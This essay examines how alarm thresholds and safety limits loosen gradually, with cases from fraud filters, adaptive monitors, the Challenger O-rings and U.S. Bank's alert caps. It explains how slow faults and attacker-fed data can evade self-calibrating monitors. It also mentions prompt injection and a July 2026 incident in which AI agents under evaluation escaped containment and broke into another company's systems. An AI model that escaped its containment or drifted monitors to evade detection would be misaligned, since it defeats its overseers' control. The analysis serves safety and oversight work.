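# Normalization of deviance in automated systems that gradually adjust their own thresholds

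## How an automated threshold can move without anyone deciding to loosen it

Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures caused no disaster. Each harmless departure makes the next seem more ordinary, until people treat former warning signs as routine.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA had come to see the trouble with the shuttle's O-ring seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out that the people who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe, and that their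 organisation had kept giving them reasons to believe it. They see the same pressures at work in AI companies, though they concede that the evidence so far would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower complaint, reported by Willison (2025), that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe without any guarantee that it is.

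These accounts concern people, but software can reach a similar result by other means. Many alarms, filters and permission systems now adjust their own limits. A limit that moves a little every week can end up far from where its designers set it, without anyone deciding to put it there.

### The parts of an alarm

Radar, the fraud filter of the payment company Stripe, gives each card payment a score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, a higher score means that fraud is more likely. A threshold is the score or value at which a system raises an alert, blocks an action or asks a person to decide. Suppose a shop blocks every payment that scores 75 or more. An honest customer buys an expensive camera while travelling, and the filter blocks the payment because it scores 80. This is a false positive. A thief tests a stolen card on a small purchase, which scores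 60 and goes through. This is a missed case, or false negative. Loosening a threshold means moving it so that the system flags fewer cases. If the shop raises its threshold to 85, the filter will block fewer honest customers but let more thieves through.

No fraud-detection setting eliminates both missed fraud and false alarms. An older Stripe guide for card issuers, now marked as deprecated, gives rough figures. When the tools were tuned to prevent fraud, they caught 25 to 30 percent of all fraud by volume, but only 10 to 15 percent of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. When they were tuned to approve more payments, 25 to 30 percent of flagged charges were fraudulent, but the tools caught only 10 to 15 percent of the fraud.

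False positives also come to light sooner than missed fraud. A customer whose card fails at the till complains at once. Missed fraud may surface weeks later as a disputed charge. Some never surfaces, because some card issuers settle fraud internally and do not report it to the card network. Anyone who tunes an alarm by its known errors will therefore hear more about the false positives.

Many alarms also use a baseline, the record of past behaviour that new events are compared with. A purchase of 900 euros stands out against a history of small grocery bills. If the cardholder starts buying electronics every month, the history changes, and the same purchase gets a lower score even though the shop's threshold stays at 75.

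That last case shows why the number in the settings can mislead. The effective threshold, the level at which cases actually get flagged, can move without anyone changing a setting. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores text and images between 0 and 1 for categories such as violence and harassment. The company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". If a developer blocks messages at 0.8, a message that scored 0.82 under the old model could score 0.74 under the new one and pass. An upgrade could also tighten the filter. In both cases, the developer's configuration file would stay the same.

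### Four ways a threshold loosens

The most direct way is retuning to cut false alarms. Microsoft's security product Sentinel has had a preview feature that uses analysts' past incident closures to suggest "entities" that correlate strongly with false positives. An analyst accepts a suggestion by clicking a plus sign beside the entity, and the detection rule then excludes it. The justification is that these alarms have wasted analysts' time, and it is often a good one. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) warn in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* that a mass of non-critical alarms can overwhelm administrators and make them more likely to ignore later ones.

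Some systems retune by formula. The monitor for AI agents in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares users' prompts with sample texts of unwanted behaviour, each of which carries a weight. When users label the resulting alerts, a retraining command multiplies a sample's weight by 0.7 for each false alarm and by 1.1 for each correct alert, within fixed bounds. It takes four correct alerts to make up for one false alarm, so a sample that is right three times out of four loses about 7 percent of its weight with every four labelled alerts. *Nautilus Compass* does run the adapted set through the full evaluation alongside the original, a check that many retuning routines lack.

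With a quota, people fix the number of alerts, and the limit changes with the volume of cases. Managers usually set the quota according to how many alerts their staff can read. If the number of suspicious transactions then doubles and the quota stays the same, half of the cases that would once have raised an alert no longer do. The limit has moved because the business grew, and the only recorded justification is the size of the team.

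A quota can also take the form of a fixed share, and then an algorithm can enforce it step by step. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the standard rule:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the last reading raised an alarm and 0 if not, α is the share of readings that should raise one, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each reading without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine such readings cancel one alarm, so the rule holds the alarm rate at one in ten.

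Summing the update rule over any period shows that the number of alarms above target equals the net rise in the threshold divided by η. As long as the threshold stays within some bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must be 10 percent, whatever happens to the system being monitored. Atarmla calls the guarantee "a property of the update rule, not of the world". If a fault permanently raises every reading by 2 units, the monitor produces 40 extra alarms (2 divided by 0.05) and then returns to its usual rate, with a threshold 2 units higher. A slow fault is harder to notice because its extra alarms are spread over a longer period. In one simulation, a fault grew slowly to eight times the standard deviation of the background noise, and the alarm rate, measured over a moving window, never rose above 14 percent. A sudden fault half that size raised it to 26 percent. The results are exact for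 this rule and a single stream of scores, and approximate for thresholds computed over a sliding window.

A threshold can also loosen without any target, when software relearns its baseline from recent data. Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* describes this method in software that monitors computer systems. Every day the software takes the minute-by-minute measurements of the previous seven days, finds their 99th percentile, and adds a multiple of the normal fluctuation to get the new threshold. The software makes this change itself, on the grounds that recent data describe the present better than old data do. But seven days contain 10,080 minutes, and one percent of that is about 101. A disk that runs badly for two hours on Monday therefore supplies enough bad readings to lift the 99th percentile into their range, and an equally bad spell later that week may raise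 no alert. The threshold comes back down once those readings are more than a week old, unless the disk keeps getting slowly worse and new bad readings replace them. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who exploits a self-updating detector by feeding it false data, always inside the accepted range, until the threshold has shifted far enough for the real attack to pass.

A threshold can also move as permissions and exceptions accumulate. In this case, the threshold is the line between what a system may do alone and what it must ask about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs many commands. If a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a request to run a project's tests, that creates a standing rule for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The program offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so each rule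 is narrow and the user can see its scope. The user adds the rule on the grounds that the action was harmless and being asked was a nuisance.

An organisation can do the same on a larger scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an imagined company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The company reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on this one, so the same permissions carry more risk than they did when reviewed.

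Some of these cases are fully automatic, and others combine human and machine choices. Dynatrace's daily recalculation and Atarmla's tracking rule run without anyone's approval once an engineer has switched them on. Each Sentinel exclusion and each Claude Code standing rule needs a click. A quota is in between, because a manager sets the number and the volume of business then determines the threshold. Stripe has moved its customers towards the automatic end. According to its *Radar risk settings*, merchants can choose between more protection and more revenue, and the new settings will manage the block threshold for them. Where a person does click, the choice is real but small, because the analyst decides about one noisy server and the programmer about one command, without seeing the whole list.

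### Why systems adapt at all

Raising a fixed threshold is maintenance when normal conditions have changed. Dynatrace gives the example of a disk whose early write times would suggest a limit of 20 milliseconds. When the disk later carries a heavier load, its normal write times rise, and the old limit produces a stream of false positives until someone resets it by hand. The people on call gain nothing from those alerts and may learn to ignore the next one.

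Adaptation can also tighten a limit. When Stripe's software detects an attack on a merchant, it temporarily blocks more payments, then returns the threshold to the merchant's default once the threat has passed. That return loosens the threshold, but only as far as the default. Planned loosening can also be sensible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation widens an AI agent's access in stages, uses continuous evaluation to decide when to do so, and withdraws access after failures.

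Still, a monitor that tolerates harmless change can miss real faults, and better engineering cannot remove this limit. Suppose a monitor must not raise an alarm for harmless drift of up to one unit a day in either direction. If a fault climbs by two units a day while the harmless drift falls by one, the readings climb by one unit a day, exactly as they could under harmless drift alone. No detector that has only the readings can tell the two cases apart, however long it runs. Atarmla proves more generally that a monitor that must tolerate drift up to a given speed cannot be relied on to detect faults that grow at up to twice that speed, however large they become. This is a worst case, and a detector may do better on average where harmless drift rarely runs opposite to the fault.

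### The total against the steps

A useful way to judge whether a threshold should have been loosened is to ask whether each step was justified by its own evidence, and whether the total change would have been approved if someone had proposed it all at once. The size or direction of the change is not enough to judge by, because some loosening is right and some is not.

Suppose the shop that blocks payments at 75 uses a routine that raises the threshold by one point a month for fifteen months, each time because customers complained and fraud showed no visible increase. An ordinary review could find a step that had no evidence behind it. The problem is harder to find when every step passes review but the total change is unacceptable. If each point lets through 1 percent more fraud, while the monthly figures vary by 5 percent for unrelated reasons, no one could detect the effect of a single step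 in a monthly review. Yet after fifteen steps the shop is letting through about 16 percent more fraud than at the start. The owner might well have refused a proposal to go from 75 to 90 in one move.

The second part of the test has to use present conditions. An engineer who knows about the disk's heavier load would approve the whole rise from 20 milliseconds in one go, so the disk passes. This part of the test also requires a record of the starting point and a person with the authority to say no. A system that overwrites its own settings every night may lack either one. Even with both, reasonable people may disagree about what they would have approved.

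Barkett and colleagues suggest an easier check, which they devised for the safety policies of AI companies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. For a threshold, the equivalent check is whether changes follow evidence about risk or something else, such as complaints, workload or the volume of business. An alert quota does badly on this check from the start, because a busier month raises the limit without providing any evidence that the cases just under it are harmless.

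## Challenger's O-rings: how an organisation moved its own limit

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. By then, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had spent more than four years revising their view of how much damage a joint could safely sustain. They left an unusually full record of these revisions, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out in its 1986 report.

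### A limit of zero

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the heat of the burning fuel. The primary ring had to hold the gas in, and the secondary ring was the backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings, so the original limit on heat damage was zero.

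In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in 1979 that Thiokol's position on the design was "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the basic design but used larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the fit. In 1980 it listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that it did not know whether the backup would work once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

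### How damage became acceptable

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). This was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, the type assembled at the launch site. Yet nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

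In 1982, Marshall's managers concluded from new tests that they could not rely on the secondary ring after the joint had opened. That December they removed the word "redundant" from the joint's classification. The joint no longer met a shuttle programme rule requiring such parts to survive a single failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials later said it did so to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed the waiver denied it. Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

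O-rings were damaged again in February 1984, on flight 41-B, and this time Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held its seal. Marshall concluded in its tracking record that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and NASA approved the next flight on the understanding that some erosion might occur. NASA had moved its limit from zero to 0.090 inches, and the worst tested damage exceeded the worst predicted damage by about 5.5 percent.

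Damage then became common, partly because of a safety check. After assembly, crews forced air into the space between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas onto the ring. In the booster's nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known the holes could contribute to erosion.

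In January 1985, flight 51-C took off with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the coldest launch so far. Soot had passed the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring. Thiokol reported that the cold had made this more likely and that the next flight could show the same behaviour, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". The analysis at Marshall ran to 18 pages. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that left out the temperature and justified the risk partly by the joint's redundancy, even though NASA had officially stopped treating the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

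Flight 51-B, in April 1985, exceeded the new limit. When Thiokol took a nozzle joint apart that June, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why a failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the similar prediction for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the low-pressure leak check had probably missed a bad ring, and that a check at 200 pounds would catch the next one. The response was to increase the test pressure and leave the field-joint analysis unchanged.

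### Six waivers in a row

In July 1985, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the nozzle joint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. The Presidential Commission's hearing record lists six flights: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. Hot gas eroded a nozzle ring on four of them.

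Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required the reviewers to ask whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". They therefore judged new damage against the record of earlier damage, so each shuttle that returned with worse ring damage widened the range of what counted as normal. Another member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that as the experience of erosion went up, the criteria for flight had gone up too. Mulloy agreed, at least for the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal.

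In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in Marshall's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 the people who ran the system marked the problem as closed. Challenger's readiness review therefore listed no open launch constraint, and the shuttle flew on 28 January without a recorded waiver.

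On the evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Their evidence included tests from the previous year, in which a ring at 100 degrees Fahrenheit stayed in contact with a metal surface that moved away from it. At 75 degrees the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But the managers compared only the past flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, three had heat damage in a field joint. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had such damage, and Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees.

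### A crack one-third of the way through

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, thought the managers had misunderstood the damage to the rings. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, he examined one argument for letting Challenger fly. Gas had eroded the rings on flight 51-C to a depth of one-third of their radius, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three.

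Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. An engineer may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unusually heavy traffic or hidden flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the design did not allow for any crack. Erosion of the rings was likewise a sign that the joint was behaving in a way its designers had not foreseen, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to say how bad it could get.

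The calculations did not supply that understanding. Thiokol's model of erosion rested partly on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and the data points differed from the curve by up to a factor of two in either direction. That scatter alone meant it was quite possible for erosion to be twice as deep as predicted.

Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the shuttle's main engines in the same way, although the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. At first, an engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied this rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The old factor of two would have set the limit at half that time or less, but NASA set it at the full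 1,375 seconds. Finally, some argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights. But the evidence that cracks grew slowly enough for this to be safe came from only three engines.

### Gamblers or believers

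Many people have read this record as evidence of gambling. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risk apparently because they had got away with it last time, and Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette. In the harshest version, managers under pressure to launch on time knew the danger, broke their own rules and took the chance.

Diane Vaughan began with roughly that version, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she gave it up in the thirteenth month of her research, after examining three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and finding that all three had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle, because NASA required its engineers to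 judge whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that people had made it by conforming to the rules and habits of their workplace.

In this account, the sincere belief that the joint was safe enough grew through a sequence repeated flight after flight. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight then made that decision a precedent for the next one. Some of the damage seemed to have a one-off cause, and several clean flights could follow a repair. Once damage became frequent, engineers treated it as routine. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced the risk assessments that justified earlier ones.

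Production pressure influenced decisions mainly through habit. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget at the start and then judged the programme by its efficiency, so its staff took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes had taken up far more time than O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas an eroded ring had no serious economic consequences.

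Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how an organisation's ordinary layers and divisions hide a danger without anyone concealing it. Arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. NASA headquarters did receive a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985, and the Presidential Commission judged that it should have led to repairs before the next flight. But the briefing also included the conclusion that it was safe to continue flying. Oversight was also weak because outside safety inspectors came only now and then, and they learned of a problem only if NASA's own engineers had defined it as serious.

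Vaughan is more convincing about the vocabulary than about the launch constraint. She treats the constraint as a demand for an extra review, as did Mulloy. But Marshall's written definition required a good reason to think that the problem would not occur on the coming flight, and it kept occurring. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to the next level of management, which it failed to do. At least one engineer had seen the danger plainly. In a July 1985 memo, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe", another word in the memo, was a standard category in NASA's paperwork, but "fear" was not. When Boisjoly read Vaughan's draft, he objected, "You make us sound like puppets."

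Still, these facts do not show that the managers knew they were gambling. The gambling theory also does not easily explain why engineers, whose job was safety, agreed with the managers for so long. And Feynman's criticism of the argument from past flights applies equally if everyone who made that argument was sincere.

### Drift, and the trouble with hindsight

Scott Snook described a similar process, "practical drift", which Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote as the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". Each group streamlines its own work, which does little harm until an emergency forces the groups to work closely together and their practices are incompatible. At NASA, by contrast, much of the drift was in the written criteria themselves, so an inspector who compared practice with the current rules would have missed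 it. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", as Barkett and colleagues summarise it, puts more weight on competition, which pushes an organisation towards the edge of safe operation through small adaptations, each making the next easier to justify.

One objection to all these theories is that drift is easy to see only after an accident. Anyone who starts from a disaster can find small compromises that preceded it, while organisations that made similar compromises without harm are not investigated. Barkett and colleagues accept that their historical cases, which also include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Knowing the outcome can also skew the evidence. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion the night before Challenger's launch, and Vaughan notes that the Commission called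 as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch.

Vaughan warned in her 1996 book that the same pressures would produce another accident. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk. The accident closely matches her warning, although a single prediction without a date is modest support for a theory.

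The O-ring record is a better answer to the objection, because some of the warning signs could be recognised without knowing the outcome. By the end of June 1985, anyone with the figures could have compared 0.171 inches with the predicted maximum of 0.090 and the original limit of zero. The temperature comparison needed only a list of past flights.

### From NASA to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's idea to systems that let a language model's output trigger real actions. Such systems are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies then relax their precautions or drop human review because "it worked last time". People who approve an agent's actions one by one may become less careful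 in the same way. The reasoning is the same as at NASA, but it is even weaker here because an attacker, unlike an O-ring, may look for the moment when a failure would do the most damage.

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, find counterparts to production pressure, false assurance, structural secrecy and weak oversight at the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies compete to release models first. When a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Safety researchers may lack the authority to change a release decision, and companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. The field is also young and has few settled standards, so a practice that would count as a deviation elsewhere can become the standard.

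Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that a safeguard failed, but not that OpenAI had gradually lowered its standards. They acknowledge other weak points in the comparison with NASA. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did.

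Both arguments are about people and organisations, not algorithms. In Rehberger's example, the model remains as unreliable as before, and it is people's trust that grows. A formula that raises an alarm threshold has no beliefs, no career and no launch date, so Vaughan's explanation cannot apply to it in full. But the formula may still produce the same sequence of limits, and settings and logs can reveal that sequence. The Challenger case suggests the following questions to ask about a machine:

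- Can anyone still find the original limit? The O-rings had one, and it was zero. A later comparison needs a fixed reference, meaning an earlier version, standard or data set that people keep unchanged.
- Does the system, or the person tuning it, treat a quiet period as evidence that a looser limit is safe? A threshold that loosens for another reason, such as a shortage of staff, may be just as dangerous, but that is not normalization of deviance.
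- Does the record of past behaviour define what is normal, as NASA's "experience base" did?
- Do reviewers rely on a step test, a check that compares a change only with the version just before it?
- Can the meaning of a failure change while the limit stays the same? NASA's turbine blades had no failures once cracks stopped counting.
- Do exceptions expire, or does someone renew them by routine? Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row.
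- Which errors cost the operator time or money? A lost parachute was expensive at once, while an eroded ring cost almost nothing until the day it failed.
- Do missed dangers reach a person who can stop the system, and does that person have any source of information besides the system itself?

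## U.S. Bank's alert caps, 2004 to 2014

American law requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A large bank handles too many transactions for people to read, so software picks out accounts that look unusual and investigators decide which ones to report. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest, came to set its threshold for an alert according to how many alerts its staff could handle, a number that fell while the bank grew.

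The facts are largely undisputed. In 2018 the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as accurate, and in return prosecutors deferred criminal charges against the company.

### A quota instead of a score

In April 2004 U.S. Bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring program. One part of it, Security Blanket, scored each month's transactions by how unexpected they were for the customer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) in a parallel civil case, the software then added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on the highest totals. From 2005 the bank also ran "Queries", rules that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator read each alert and decided whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report.

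A bank can set the limit for such a program in two ways. It can pick a score that represents a certain level of risk and examine every account above it, whether there are 300 in a month or 3,000. Or it can pick a number of alerts and examine only that many accounts, starting with the highest score. U.S. Bank used a fixed number, as the vendor recommended, so nobody chose the threshold score, and it was whatever score the last account on the list had.

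As with any quota, this threshold moves as the business grows. For example, a hypothetical bank with 1 million accounts and 500 alerts a month examines one account in 2,000. If it grows to 2 million accounts without changing any settings, it examines one in 4,000. If the new customers behave like the old ones, the lowest score that gets examined might rise from 80 to 85, and investigators would no longer examine an account scoring 82.

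The threshold also moves when customers behave differently. If a criminal group opens 200 accounts that all score near the top, the software still raises 500 alerts, and 200 other accounts drop off the list. A manager who watches the monthly total will see nothing unusual, as with the self-adjusting alarm that Atarmla analysed.

### Fewer alerts at a larger bank

U.S. Bank also lowered the cap, from 1,500 Security Blanket alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In the illustrative bank that doubled in size, the two changes together would cut the share of accounts examined sixfold, from one in 667 to one in 4,000. Anyone who read only the decisions about the cap would see a threefold reduction.

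A "tuning committee" made the cuts. It kept no minutes of its Security Blanket meetings, but the usual reason in project memos was that investigators should concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. This was plausible. Query alerts had historically produced more reports than Security Blanket alerts. A consultant later estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the cap at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of lowering it to 500. The higher cap would have produced at most 16,500 extra alerts over those 33 months, so about one in 30 would have led to a report, or somewhat more if the cut came partway through.

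But the bank also limited the Queries. It had only 22 of them, and it capped the six that usually produced the most alerts. The minutes of the Query meetings record no reason for this. The bank acknowledged in internal notes as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item".

For some Queries about wire transfers, the loosening happened after the software had generated alerts. Staff used a "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate, and until 2014 the bank had no written procedure for it. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire activity, some of them perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. The effective threshold depended on how far down the queue the investigators got, so it did not appear in the software's settings.

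Under another rule, once a Query had flagged an account, no Query could flag it again for 90 days, however high the new score and even if the first alert had led to a report. If a Query flagged an account in January, an investigator found an innocent explanation, and money laundering began there in February, the Queries would raise no alert until April.

The bank was severely short of staff. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators, or 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Competitors hired investigators away because U.S. Bank paid below the market rate. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that suspicious activity reports would be 47 percent higher that year than in 2007, and law enforcement inquiries 123 percent higher. He said staff had grown by 15.6 percent over the same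 period and were "stretched dangerously thin". He asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

That July, employees proposed a database to track subpoenas and other legal demands about customers. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was not practical until he had the staff to handle the alerts. The bank rejected even a narrower version limited to grand jury demands, although such a demand is good evidence that an account deserves a look.

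### Testing below the line

From at least 2007, the bank carried out below-threshold testing on several Queries to find out whether their alert limits were too high. Investigators examined a sample of cases just under the limit as if they had raised alerts. Lowering the limit would achieve little unless more than a few of these cases deserved a report.

This test works even when nobody remembers the original limit, because investigators judge each case by the legal definition of a suspicious transaction, which does not change with the bank's workload. The bank normally learns the truth only about accounts it investigates, a problem that fraud models share, so the test also lets the bank examine cases it would otherwise never learn about.

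In the December 2009 memo, the anti-money-laundering officer reported that staff had tested 47 items less than 10 percent outside the threshold, and that 17 had led to reports. He gave the rate as 26 percent, although 17 out of 47 is 36 percent. He warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should be working more alerts.

The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests reported average rates of 30 to 80 percent over the previous year for the four Queries he tested. The US Department of Justice's complaint repeats that range, while FinCEN gives an average of 50 percent. The two figures are compatible if the range describes the separate Queries and 50 percent is the average across them.

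Those rates are much higher than in the bank's later large-scale review of old transactions, where about 9 percent of the new alerts led to reports. However, the tests covered only cases just below the limit on these four Queries, and the rate would probably have fallen further down the list. Applying 50 percent to everything the bank left unread would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the total number of missed reports.

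Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but had no one to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. According to the minutes, a "majority" of the customers in question would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this argument had admitted that it was based on a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in that sample had risen above the threshold. Another flaw was that a customer could go on laundering money until the review. The bank has since agreed that it stopped mainly because the tests kept revealing suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them.

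A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the cap on Security Blanket. In February 2013, staff replaced the fixed number with score thresholds. The bank could have used such thresholds in 2004, but staff now based them on the old quota, choosing scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month. Monthly totals then ranged from 380 to 610. A step test comparing February with January would have shown roughly the same number of alerts, even though the number had fallen by two-thirds since 2004. The caps on Queries stayed in place until 2014.

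### What the bank had missed

In February 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting alerts. After months of incomplete answers, the bank's new chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers. In 2015 the OCC ordered the bank to recheck old transactions using the corrected rules. This look-back produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million.

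The caps were responsible for only some of these reports. Others came from customers whose risk the bank had rated badly, or from Western Union transfers that people without accounts had made at its branches and that SearchSpace had never examined. The government's two documents divide up the reports differently:

| Source of the late reports | US Department of Justice's complaint | FinCEN's assessment |
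|---|---:|---:|
| Alert caps and Query coverage, periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | 987 |
| Second review of Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | not listed | 541 |
| High-risk customers | 136 | 162 |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | 431 |
| Total of the listed items | 1,554 | 2,121 |

FinCEN adds the first two rows and attributes 1,528 reports, covering more than $318 million of activity, to alert suppression. The complaint links 987 reports, covering more than $220 million, to the caps and related changes. The smaller number is the better measure of the caps' effect, because the second review of Queries covered a period that began more than a year after the bank had lifted the caps. Even the 987 include reports that the bank filed because it had widened what its Queries searched for.

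However, each look-back covered only about six months of a practice that had lasted for years. The consultant also sampled accounts that had fallen below the limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for activity in 26 of 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 and in 21 of 97 accounts from Security Blanket. The complaint estimates that the bank lost up to 6,000 "productive" alerts to the 90-day rule in 2013 on three Queries alone, and FinCEN puts the figure at 6,888. These figures count suspicions rather than crimes, so they do not show how much money laundering the bank let through.

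The US Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists penalties of $528 million, including a $75 million fine from the OCC, and a further $70 million for FinCEN. The Federal Reserve (2018) added a $15 million penalty. The criminal case also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. The Star Tribune reported that Andy Cecere, the chief executive, said the company accepted responsibility for the past deficiencies. By then the bank had replaced SearchSpace and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

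### Habit or concealment

The software contributed to this failure only by ranking accounts and stopping at a fixed number, which meant that growth alone could raise the effective threshold. People, not the software, lowered the quota and later converted it into a score. The software also did not learn from past alerts that a looser limit was safe.

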